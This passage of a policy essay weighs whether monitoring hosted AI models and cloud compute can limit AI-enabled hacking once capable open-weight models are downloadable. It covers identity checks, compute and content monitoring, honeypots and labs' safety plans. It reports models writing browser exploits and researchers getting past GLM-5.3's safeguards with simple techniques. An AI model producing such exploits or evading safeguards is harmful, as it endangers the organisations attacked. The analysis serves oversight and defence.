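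Supporters of monitoring reply that the gap gives defenders time to repair their software. Project Glasswing's partners had about five months before attackers could download a comparable model. A study mentioned by Mediafax compared 13 large American firms that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of firm it chose.

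Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. A few months' lead is therefore very useful to a browser maker that can update its users within days, but much less useful to a hospital that waits a year to update its booking software.

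Another reply is that attackers have kept using hosted models despite the risk of detection, including the espionage and extortion groups that Anthropic caught. This is good evidence that some serious attackers valued a better model more than secrecy, or expected stolen keys to hide them. But the newest cases in Anthropic's report date from August, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only at the end of that month, so the report can't show what the same groups would choose now. Hacktron points out that researchers with access to the best hosted models produced almost all the recent high-profile exploits, and that nothing comparable has come from open-weight models. Those researchers had permission and published their work, though, and a criminal who succeeded with a private copy of GLM-5.3 would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

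### What cloud companies could notice

A third reply is that large operations still need rented computers, which somebody can monitor. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes, so the model would need at least ten data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or five if the user compressed it to half that size. Few criminals own such equipment, but they can break into other people's machines, and states have their own.

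A small attack needs very little computing time. AISI estimated that processing 100 million tokens on its simulated company network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Vals paid two or three dollars for each DeepSeek attempt. A cloud company would have no reason to notice a bill of that size. The need to rent computing therefore hardly constrains someone attacking one hospital, though it does constrain someone attacking thousands of organisations at once.

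In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider what cloud companies could do about this. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services. They argue that testing a model before release is becoming less informative, because users can make it more capable afterwards by giving it tools or more computing time. With enough computing time, a small model can sometimes match a larger one. This helps attackers who have only open-weight models, but the extra computing also makes their work more visible to whoever rents them the machines.

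Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, as banks do. This would make it harder to rent a large cluster under a false name, without anyone having to read prompts. But Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer refused by one company can split the work among several others, or across several countries.

The United States has no clearly settled rule on identity checks for cloud customers. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Ansari says the order imposed this duty, but it told the Commerce Department to write the rules, and in January 2024 the department published only a proposal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the proposal also relied on an older order, so the revocation did not necessarily end it. In spring 2026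 Ansari still rated identity checks as "near-term" rather than ready for use, and Goemans and colleagues noted that others had proposed them and that critics had judged them incompatible with privacy rules. A rule for foreign customers would also miss an attacker who rented machines through an American front company.

Cloud companies could also monitor customers' use of computing power. They already record how many processors each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Ansari cites software that identified the training of AI models with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 doesn't need to train anything, so the cloud company would have to distinguish one use of a finished model from another.

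Goemans and colleagues doubt that spikes in computing use would reveal hacking. Searching code for vulnerabilities benefits from a lot of computing time, so in principle it could cause a spike. But they are uncertain whether the spike is, or will remain, large enough to stand out from ordinary workloads. Their doubt seems justified, since a company whose AI agents write software all night might use as much computing power as an intruder.

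Inspecting content would be more informative and more intrusive. When a cloud company runs the model for its customers, Goemans and colleagues suggest that software could keep and examine logs only after a highly precise classifier had flagged a particular kind of misuse. A customer who rents bare machines and installs GLM-5.3 on them is harder to inspect, because the cloud company would have to look inside the customer's own system. Goemans and colleagues think this might require advances in confidential computing, and question whether inspection on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially workable.

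They consider the methods most promising in combination. A classifier's warning together with a spike in computing use might justify opening selected logs, unless the customer was a verified security firm doing its normal work. With bare machines there is usually no such warning, so the cloud company has only the customer's name and billing records. Those would help police trace an attacker after a break-in but would seldom prevent the break-in.

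### Watching attacks instead of users

Governments and security companies can also study attacks without reading customers' prompts, because attacks leave evidence with the victim whichever model the attacker used. Victims report intrusions, and researchers set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that look vulnerable and record what intruders do. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, catalogues flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

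The PHP flaws show what such data can reveal. Hacktron reports heavy scanning and many attempted attacks in the days after disclosure, including successful attacks on one researcher's honeypots. But there was no convincing public evidence of mass exploitation, and as of October 26 neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue. Millions of servers were vulnerable but apparently few had been broken into, which suggests that the widespread availability of capable models had not yet made large-scale attacks easy.

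Hacktron's two explanations are that stolen data is hard to turn into money and carries a risk of prison, and that the open-weight models available to most criminals could not adapt the exploit to each new target. The counts fit both explanations equally well. They may also be too low. Honeypots attract attackers who scan the whole internet but provide little information about those who target a particular hospital, and a flaw can enter the catalogue only after somebody has discovered an attack that used it.

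Working out whether an attacker used AI is even harder. A server receives the same commands whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. Thousands of requests a second suggest automation, but ordinary scanning programs have worked that fast for decades. Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's files and find signs that a model wrote the code. GuidePoint Security's consultant said in June that many of the AI-written exploits researchers had found were not very good. This may be partly because clumsy code is easier to recognise as a model's work, while a good exploit could pass for an expert's. Identifying the particular model is harder still. Hugging Face detected the July break-in but did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI told it.

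Analysts could instead look for a rise in attacks after a new open-weight model is released, but the cause of a rise is hard to identify when releases come close together. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3, so a rise in exploited flaws that autumn might be due to either model, both, or the many newly published fixes that attackers could study. Data on attacks can still show governments whether the total harm is growing and which systems most urgently need fixing. It can't show whether monitoring is working, because a fall in attacks through hosted models and a rise through open-weight ones might leave the total unchanged.

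### Where a developer's safety plan stops

Safety plans have the same limit as monitoring. OpenAI can promise to pause its own training, and Anthropic can withhold Mythos, but neither binds Z.ai. Z.ai did delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that it also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. They quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. A month later, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards with simple techniques.

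One company's release can also weaken another's safety plan. OpenAI's plan lets it adjust its requirements in response to a competitor's release, and GLM-5.3 could give it a reason to do so. But it would be hard to argue that OpenAI's safeguards no longer matter, since OpenAI's models are still better than GLM-5.3 at the hardest exploits.

The fifth premise is therefore true mainly of attacks that need the best models, such as taking over a well-defended browser, because attackers can get models that capable only from a provider that could be keeping records. The premise is already doubtful for attacks on small, poorly defended organisations. Kimi K3 completed all of AISI's simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, and anyone with enough hardware can run a model like it as many times as they want. If the gap stays at four to seven months, people will be able to download models as capable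 as Astra in the first half of 2027.
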